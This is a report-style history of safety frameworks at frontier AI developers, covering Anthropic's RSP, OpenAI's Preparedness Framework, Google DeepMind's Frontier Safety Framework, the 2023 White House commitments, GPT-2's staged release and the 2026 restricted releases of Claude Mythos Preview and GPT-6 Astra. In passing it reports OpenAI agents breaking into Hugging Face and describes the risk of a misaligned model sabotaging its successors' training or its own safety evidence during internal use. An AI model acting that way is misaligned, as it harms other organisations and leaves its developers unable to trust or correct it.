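# Safety practice at frontier AI developers before and after the first scaling policies of 2023

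## The two periods and the policies that divide them

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most here. Each has a safety framework, a public policy that links the dangerous capabilities of its models to the safeguards the company will apply. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

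Safety work at these companies began before the first scaling policies. In the four and a half years before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), developers, especially OpenAI, had withheld models, released them in stages, kept them on their own servers, brought in outsiders to attack them, and set up a committee to approve releases. It is therefore easy to credit the first frameworks with practices that developers already had.

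### What a developer controls, and when

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, over weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the model gives useful output. Anyone who then has a copy of the weights and the hardware to run the model can use it without the developer's knowledge and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

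A developer can give customers access to a model without handing over the weights by offering an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests to the model, which runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter the traffic, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses these controls if the weights are published or stolen. This is why protecting the weights is among the most common items in safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists it in eleven of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

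A developer can act at three stages of a model's life: while it trains the model, while only its own staff use it, and when it lets the public use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the stages almost the same way, into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

During training, the developer can delay a run, halt it, or isolate the machines. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should take place without live internet access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the steps that Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, recently took to slow down. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that one step was to move the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, so that it could first improve the protection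 of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

Internal use is easy to overlook because nobody outside the company sees it. Employees may work with a model for weeks before its release, and the model may write code that runs on the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. If a company checks its models only before public release, the checks come too late for that risk.

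Public release is the most familiar of the three moments, and mistakes made then can be the hardest to undo. A developer can revoke API access but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

To decide what to do at any of these moments, a developer needs to know what the model is capable of, and it has two main ways of finding out. In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses, so the results depend on who is trying and for how long. A capability evaluation is a repeatable test of whether a model can do something dangerous, which lets a developer compare results across models. Anthropic's biological evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, included trials of how much the model helped novices, a measure of how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions, according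 to METR. The two methods overlap in practice. A red-teamer who finds a worrying ability may well turn it into an evaluation, and an evaluation will make the model look weaker than it is if nobody has tried hard to get the model to pass.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2, a text generator, in steps of increasing size |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers its successor, GPT-3, through an API and keeps the weights |
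| 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI begin the joint reviews that become their Deployment Safety Board |
| April 2022 | OpenAI opens DALL-E 2, an image generator, to a limited circle of users |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, with a public report on its risks and on the outside experts who tested it |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
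| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework, in beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 of the Preparedness Framework |
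| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with Claude Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces the RSP with a rewritten version 3.0 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 of the RSP takes effect |

The first five entries all involve OpenAI and concern release, partly because OpenAI had the most capable models to release. The earlier record therefore contains little about the other two moments, training and internal use, and a comparison between the periods has to allow for this.

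The White House commitments of July 2023 came two months before the RSP, and Anthropic and OpenAI both referred to them when presenting their own policies. OpenAI cited them in the opening lines of its autumn announcement of a new team, Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry. The team's tasks included writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering evaluations, protective actions and a governance structure, which OpenAI released in December as the Preparedness Framework.

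The idea of such a policy came from outside the large companies. METR, then called ARC Evals, dates the concept to its own work in 2023. When Anthropic announced the RSP, it thanked ARC Evals for help with the evaluations and credited it with the broader scheme that inspired the policy. The RSP added AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level is a set of safeguards, and more dangerous models need higher levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy.

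After Seoul the practice spread beyond its three founders. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by December 2025 twelve had published a policy, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Lawmakers then built on the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. What a company does under its framework in 2026 is therefore no longer purely voluntary, though the companies document their legal duties separately. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, built on its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles legal duties that go beyond the RSP in other documents.

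### The frameworks as they stand in December 2026

The newest RSP is version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. Anthropic's (2026) version history and this latest text together show nine versions in less than three years. Most of the changes were small. The large one was version 3.0 in February 2026, which separated what Anthropic promises to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The current version of Google DeepMind's policy is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The company's page on the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists versions 2.0 (February 2025) and 3.0 (September 2025) between it and the original. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, judges the update an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin, and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

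OpenAI's practice seems to have moved ahead of its published framework, so the framework alone is a poor guide to what the company now does. The newest public version appears to be version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is now more than a year and a half old. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributes the company's stronger safeguards to two developments: the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents had broken into a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and its *Path to Astra*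 still links to the April 2025 framework as the standard it applied. By November the company had also introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use) and stricter evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

The thresholds in these documents are no longer hypothetical. Astra is one example. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes another from a stock-market filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything a current model had done.

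### What a safety framework contains

The frameworks use different terms but share five parts. Each framework lists the risks that the company tracks, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which the company says it will act. It provides for tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold, with some rule about when to run them. It ties the threshold to safeguards, which are protection of the weights and limits on what users can get from the model, and to a halt in release or even development if those safeguards are not ready. It also sets out who decides. Usually an internal group reviews the evidence, executives make the decision, and a board oversees them.

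METR divides the same material more finely, into nine elements. All twelve frameworks have safeguards for deployment and some arrangement for accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting development, and only seven provide for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. The three founding companies have all nine elements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which also scores twelve frameworks, on 65 criteria, uses four headings borrowed from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power: identifying risk, analysing it, treating it and governing the process. The frameworks fit these headings closely enough to suggest that AI companies did not invent the general structure, although the use of a model's capabilities as the trigger was specific to them.

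The risks covered by the policies have changed more than the policies' structure. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023, it named persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is no longer on its list, while Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its own.

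### The question

By their own accounts at the time, developers already had some parts of this structure before September 2023. Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 measures "represent our current safety and security standards" and overlapped significantly with what it had just promised at the White House. By its own account, the lowest level of its policy therefore described existing practice. OpenAI said that its planned policy would "complement and extend our existing risk mitigation work". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credits, in its introduction, the company's practical experience with iterative deployment (releasing models one after another and learning from how people use them).

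Neither company claimed that all its practices were old, however. Anthropic pointed to a difference at ASL-3, where it would not deploy a model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The test in this example stayed the same, but the company now said in advance what a bad result would oblige it to do. Someone who compared only the names of practices would miss this change and count red-teaming as either wholly new or not new at all.

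Judging what the frameworks changed requires knowing which practices already existed. Legislators have begun to require frameworks, and critics object when a company loosens one. Both assume that the documents affect what developers do. If outside testing was already routine by the time of GPT-4, its presence in a framework is weak evidence for that assumption. If no developer had tied a safeguard to a capability threshold before the frameworks, earlier practice would not replace the thresholds a company abandons.

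The later period is complicated too, because no single text sets out what the frameworks introduced. The RSP has nine versions, the Frontier Safety Framework four and the Preparedness Framework two, and a promise that was new in 2023 may have disappeared by 2026.

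## What counts as a new practice, and from which date

A practice's name is a poor guide to whether it was new, so a fair comparison has to look at what developers did and set the date on which "before" ends. If that date is the end of July 2023 instead of the end of 2022, several practices that appear to have begun with the scaling policies count as things developers had already done or promised.

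### Continuation, extension and addition

An earlier and a later practice can be alike in some ways and differ in others, so the comparison runs over four features:

- the activity itself, meaning what people do and to what standard;
- the trigger, meaning the event that sets the activity off;
- the decision, meaning who judges the result and who can overrule that judgement;
- the outside check, meaning what somebody without access to the company can verify.

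A later practice with the same standard, trigger, decision-maker and form of disclosure as an earlier one is a continuation, or a relabelled continuation if the developer has changed its name. If any of those four is new, the practice is an extension. An addition has no counterpart in the baseline. These categories are specific to this report. The companies and reviewers discussed below do not use them, and someone more interested in budgets than in triggers would define them differently.

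The categories also cover only practices that were added or extended. If a developer used to publish its test results and then stopped, that loss must be recorded next to the verdict.

### An invented case

Suppose that in 2022 a developer's head of research, when she thinks it wise, asks a virologist to spend a few days questioning a new model to see whether it gives useful help with dangerous pathogens. She reads the notes herself, and the company publishes nothing. In 2024 the same virologist does the same work, but the sessions now take place whenever a model scores above 60% on a fixed biology exam.

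This is an extension because the activity is the same but its trigger has changed. The head of research can no longer skip the session in a busy month without breaking a rule. If the company had kept the old arrangement and only renamed it a "biosecurity capability assessment", that would be a relabelled continuation. If it had left the timing to her but given a committee the power to block a release against her wishes, that would also be an extension, because who decides would have changed.

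Now suppose the 2024 rule also requires the company to stop training the model if the virologist gets usable help from it. Stopping a training run is a separate activity from the test that triggers it. If the company had never before stopped a run for such a reason or committed to doing so, the halt is an addition, not an extension, even though the test is old. Safety frameworks consist largely of such chains, in which the result of one practice triggers another, so each practice has to be classified separately.

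Whether a practice counts as new also depends on how specifically the activity is described. Nothing in any framework would count as new if the activity were "testing models", but everything would if descriptions were as narrow as "testing models that score above 60% on this exam". A workable rule is to describe an activity by what people do and what harm they are looking for, and to cover timing, authority and publicity under the other three features.

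Gaps in the record are harder to deal with, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that ran a test in 2021 and told nobody from one that ran none. So "addition" can mean only that no earlier counterpart is publicly known.

### Where the baseline ends

A baseline that ends in December 2022 includes the staged release of GPT-2, the API for GPT-3, the joint Microsoft-OpenAI reviews and the limited release of DALL-E 2. It excludes the testing of GPT-4 by outside experts and OpenAI's public report on the model's risks. A count on this basis would therefore attribute to the period of the scaling policies work that OpenAI finished six months before the first policy appeared. The early date still has an advantage, because METR places the origin of the idea of scaling policies in 2023. What developers did that year may already reflect the idea, and a baseline that stops in 2022 is free of its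 influence.

If the cutoff moves to the end of March 2023, the baseline includes GPT-4's outside testing and published risk report, so outside testing and public reporting no longer count as new practices. But this evidence covers only one model from one company. A practice OpenAI already had is still new at Google DeepMind if Google DeepMind adopts it a year later. It is therefore safest to compare each company with its own earlier practice. An industry-wide baseline can only mean that at least one leading developer was known to follow a practice.

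With a cutoff at the end of July 2023, the earlier period includes the White House commitments, so the result depends on whether a promise counts as a practice. If it does, protecting model weights, offering bounties for reported flaws and testing for help with biological weapons all predate the frameworks, which add only thresholds, conditional halts and oversight arrangements. If only conduct counts, a July cutoff gives almost the same result as a March one, because the companies had promised to act on future models and the first scaling policy followed within two months.

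Measuring from 18 September, the eve of the RSP, gives nearly the same answer as measuring from July. The main difference is testing that Anthropic mentions in the policy. It had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and, with the Alignment Research Center (the parent of ARC Evals), for the ability to act autonomously. It found the model below ASL-3 on both. Anthropic had therefore run such tests before it had a rule requiring them, much as in the invented case.

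For a study of what the policies changed, the right cutoff is 18 September 2023, the day before the RSP was published, so that practices already in place are not attributed to the policies. This cutoff biases the result towards continuity, because companies prepare for a policy before they publish it. Anthropic wrote in the RSP that it had "already started implementing" the security measures for ASL-3, so some of the practices in place on 18 September existed because of the policy published the next day. The best remedy is to keep this cutoff but mark whatever first appeared in 2023, and to record the July commitments as promises until there is evidence that someone acted on them.

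A single cutoff date also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI's framework came three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after. Any practice that either company introduced between the RSP and its own framework is counted as after the cutoff, although no framework of its own yet required it.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. Most of these commitments have a recognisable counterpart in the first responsible scaling policy (RSP).

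| What the companies promised | Counterpart in the first RSP |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and for autonomous replication |
| 2. Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | Disclosure of vulnerabilities and incidents to other developers, from ASL-3 |
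| 3. Protecting unreleased weights against intruders and insiders | Security measures from ASL-2 upwards |
| 4. Bounties or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses | Bug bounties, among the security measures |
| 5. Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-made sound and images | None |
| 6. Public reports on capabilities, limitations, safety tests and suitable uses | Model cards, and publication of test results where possible |
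| 7. Research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | None; Anthropic treated this as separate work |
| 8. Using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | None |

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes the announcement as notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. Where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any then released, and the text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as models to be exceeded. The commitments were to stay in force until there was regulation on substantially the same issues.

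Checking the red-teaming promise against the four features shows what the commitments lack. The text describes the activity in some detail, down to "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves". The trigger is a major public release, which leaves out training and internal use. No one is assigned to judge the result. The companies promise to publish the results of adversarial testing done to establish a model's "fitness for deployment", but the text gives no standard of fitness and no consequence for a model that falls short. None of the eight commitments contains a capability threshold or an undertaking to pause. Compared with these commitments, the RSP's schedule of tests during training is an extension, because it attaches a similar activity to a new trigger. The RSP's undertaking to halt has no counterpart in the July text.

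A later study of whether the companies kept these promises suggests caution about counting them as practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using what each had itself made public by the end of that year. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%.

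The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was either 17% or 22.9%, because the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. Every signatory had promised a programme to detect insider threats, but only Anthropic's public documents indicated that one existed. The others may have broken their promise, or they may equally have preferred not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues concede that full openness about the security of weights could undermine it. Apart from what the sixth commitment covered, the companies had not promised to publish any of this information.

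A high score is also hard to interpret. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report on their actions, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. Their own method could not settle this, because the automated part of their search asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September, and they guess that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the first group's score reflects how those companies already operated.

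### The British list and the Cambridge scores

In October 2023, before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies under nine headings. Answers from the seven companies in the first White House round appeared on 27 October in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). On the same day, under the same main title, the government published a list of 42 practices arranged under the nine headings, so that readers could compare the answers with it.

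The government traced six of the nine headings to commitments many leading companies had made in July: testing, reporting, security, vulnerability reports, marks of origin and safety research. These six headings cover 25 of the 42 practices. The government proposed two more, on monitoring misuse and checking training data, which cover ten practices. The remaining seven practices fall under "responsible capability scaling" and come close to outlining a safety framework. They include setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

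The government called its list a "potential menu" and said it included both practices some developers already followed and ideas still under discussion in universities and civil society. A practice being on the list is therefore not evidence that anyone was following it in 2023.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers led from Cambridge, then scored six companies, leaving out Inflection, against the government's practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it perhaps met and none for each it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned or checked each score.

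| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Security of weights; monitoring of misuse |

Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still preparing its approach, OpenAI had announced a team to write a policy, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished document. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not yet said whether its policy would include thresholds set in advance, extra safeguards at each threshold, or preparations to pause.

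The seven practices under capability scaling carried 14 of the 84 points. Anthropic led the next three companies by six or seven points, so its whole lead could have come from that heading. Google DeepMind's 75% is 63 points. If it scored nothing on capability scaling, it earned 90% of the 70 points available elsewhere. It probably earned a few points on scaling, so the true share is somewhat lower. Either way, three companies without a scaling policy had written policies on most of the other practices.

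This fits the view that thresholds and the commitments tied to them are the parts of a framework most likely to be new, while much of the rest continues or extends earlier practice. It supports that view only for the late baselines, because the answers came three months after the White House commitments and five weeks after the RSP, so they cannot show what a company had in place in December 2022. Anthropic's advantage on scaling may also partly reflect an overlap between the RSP's advisers and the list's contributors. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team had advised on the RSP, and the government thanked the Center, among others, for contributing to the list.

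The more serious limit is that the researchers scored documents that the companies had written at a government's request, under headings the government supplied. The government had also shown the companies its list of practices before publication, so they had good reason to mention anything that might count. The scoring was also lenient towards vague answers. A company whose answers earned "maybe" on all 42 practices would have scored 50%, two points above Meta. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected was worded too broadly to distinguish between them.

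Errors could also run in the other direction. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data because it seems to have taken the question to be about its users' data, so the lost points are not evidence of how it checked the data it trained on. None of the six met the practice of preparing to roll back or withdraw a model quickly in an emergency. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even without a written plan, and a developer with a well-written plan it had never rehearsed could have received both points.

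## Staged and restricted release

In a staged release, a developer releases progressively larger versions of a model, or gives progressively more users access, and studies the effects of each step before taking the next. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 over nine months of 2019 and published its reasoning along the way, so GPT-2 is probably the best-documented restricted release from before the scaling policies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI again restricted access to their most capable models, though Anthropic said its scaling policy had not required the restriction.

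### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the larger ones, the training code and the training data. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

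The company acknowledged that some researchers could build such models themselves. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote the announcement with six others.

| Date (2019) | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
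|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the process and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but they are the same models.

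From May, OpenAI also shared the larger unreleased versions with selected outsiders. Teams at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied how people respond to the models' text, how extremists might use it, what biases it carries and how well software can detect it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, summarises the partners' contract, which required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and to publish only with OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds.

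### What OpenAI and its partners found between the steps

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.

Kreps and McCain then ran a follow-up with stories they had not hand-picked. For each of three model sizes, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. All the stories continued the first sentence of the same news article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, stories from the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, those from the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and those from the full model 6.91. The difference between the two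 largest models was not statistically significant.

By November, OpenAI had trained a separate model that could tell the full GPT-2's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. If machines wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a site, a detector that erred on 5% of posts of either kind would catch 95 of the machine-written ones. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. One simple method identified text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%.

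The Middlebury researchers studied deliberate misuse by training copies of GPT-2 further on writings from four ideological camps (white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists), one copy for each camp. Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary and most of the arguments of its sources, with occasional lapses. GROVER, a detector built by another group, recognised much less of this text than of ordinary GPT-2 output, although the sample was small. Because GROVER almost never mistook human writing for machine text, the researchers thought that even a few flagged texts from one network of accounts would justify suspicion.

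OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI saw none of them write code to do so, and most appeared to know little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this monitoring could easily have missed governments and sophisticated criminal groups.

### Why the full model came out, and what could have stopped it

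In November OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full version. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and readers judged the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public. Solaiman and colleagues added that people were using GPT-2 productively, for example to correct grammar and complete computer code. They also thought secrecy no longer offered much protection, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and determined people could rebuild the full version.

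These are reasonable grounds, but most of the research had given reasons against release. Readers found the text nearly as credible as real journalism, detectors fell short of the accuracy OpenAI thought necessary, and the Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt the model. Only the monitoring was clearly reassuring, and it covered the least capable people who might misuse the model. In its August post announcing the release of a larger model, OpenAI wrote that the findings on credibility made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

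OpenAI had never said what result would make it stop the release. In May it listed the factors behind its decision, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses, but it gave no weights or limits for them. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months. It thought it "plausible" that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, but did not say how serious either would have to be.

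OpenAI compared the full model's score in the credibility survey with that of the 774-million-parameter version it had just released, and the increase of 0.19 points looked small. A developer that compares each new model only with the last can release a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous, without meeting a reason to stop. A limit fixed in February, such as an average score of 6.5, would have ruled out both models.

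Any such number would have been arbitrary in 2019, because nobody knew how a credibility score translated into harm. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare two language models' potential for misuse. They had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication and saw an urgent need for "principled decision-making frameworks", almost four years before Anthropic published one.

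### The objections, and OpenAI's reply

Critics objected from the first week. Some argued that withholding the model was pointless because others would copy it, and they were largely right about the copying. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Students at Brown University later published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. But OpenAI had claimed only to be trying to gain time, and it did gain some, since by August no one had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had announced that he would publish his own version, changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

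Others thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or at least had not substantiated it. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding the model was correct, but thought the release strategy "could have been much better" and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* complained of media coverage about research "too dangerous to release". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release, mainly because its author felt that side had received little careful thought. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

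EFF's criticism was largely fair in February, when OpenAI offered a list of fears and some sample text, because the surveys and detection figures came later. The lack of visible misuse by November doesn't show whether the fears were exaggerated, since the model may have been harmless or the delay may have prevented misuse.

A third complaint was that OpenAI wanted publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation. Nothing in the public record can prove or disprove that motive, but the attention did do some harm, as OpenAI itself attributed the forum talk about misusing GPT-2 to press coverage of its announcement.

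By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule. It said it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process" to help people who would develop powerful models later. On this view the exercise was worthwhile even if GPT-2 was not dangerous, and even after the practical case for secrecy had gone. But the exercise left out the hardest part, which is deciding in advance what would make the developer halt.

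### Other models held back before 2023

Other developers also limited the release of their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington incrementally released GROVER, which could both write and detect fake news. Hugging Face, then a maker of language software, decided not to release some of its internal models. OpenAI soon moved from releasing models in stages by size to withholding the weights, when it offered GPT-3 only through an API.

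Google held back both language and image models. It announced the conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but did not let the public try it until August 2022, when it gave access to small groups and warned that the model could still give inaccurate or offensive answers. In May 2022 it declined to release the code or a public demo of the image generator Imagen, citing the risk of misuse and the harmful stereotypes in data collected from the web.

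Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, it explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude once publicly available models had narrowed the gap. Unlike OpenAI, which had worried about what users would do with GPT-2, Anthropic said it was worried about how competitors would respond to Claude.

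Developers' attempts to hold back model weights could also fail. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened.

### Who first received Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after rating it Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. Both companies kept the weights private and extended access to one group of users after another.

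| Date (2026) | Who had access |
|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview and its successor** | |
| 24 February | Anthropic's own staff |
| Some weeks before 7 April | Several of the launch partners |
| 7 April | Eleven named outside partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| June | Trusted partners for the successor, Mythos 5; the general public for Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards |
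| **GPT-6 Astra** | |
| Before 3 September | Early users, among them the design company Canva |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations |
| The following days, as planned | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers |

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour review of its alignment before using it widely on internal systems, the first time the company had held such a review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. They received the model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Many had been using it for several weeks before the programme became public.

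The June expansion brought in power, water, healthcare and communications providers from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

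Anthropic said it needed "highly robust safeguards" against misuse before it could offer general access to such capabilities. In early June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. Later that month it released Fable 5, with extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and kept Mythos 5, which lacks those blocks, for trusted partners. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic had said what it was waiting for, but its June announcement included no measure of robustness, so outsiders could not tell when the condition had been met. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme for security professionals with three tiers, which now include an updated Mythos model.

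OpenAI's order of access is harder to reconstruct because Astra had two queues. For the model in general, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations in a vetted-access programme came first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Canva among the users that had it before launch.

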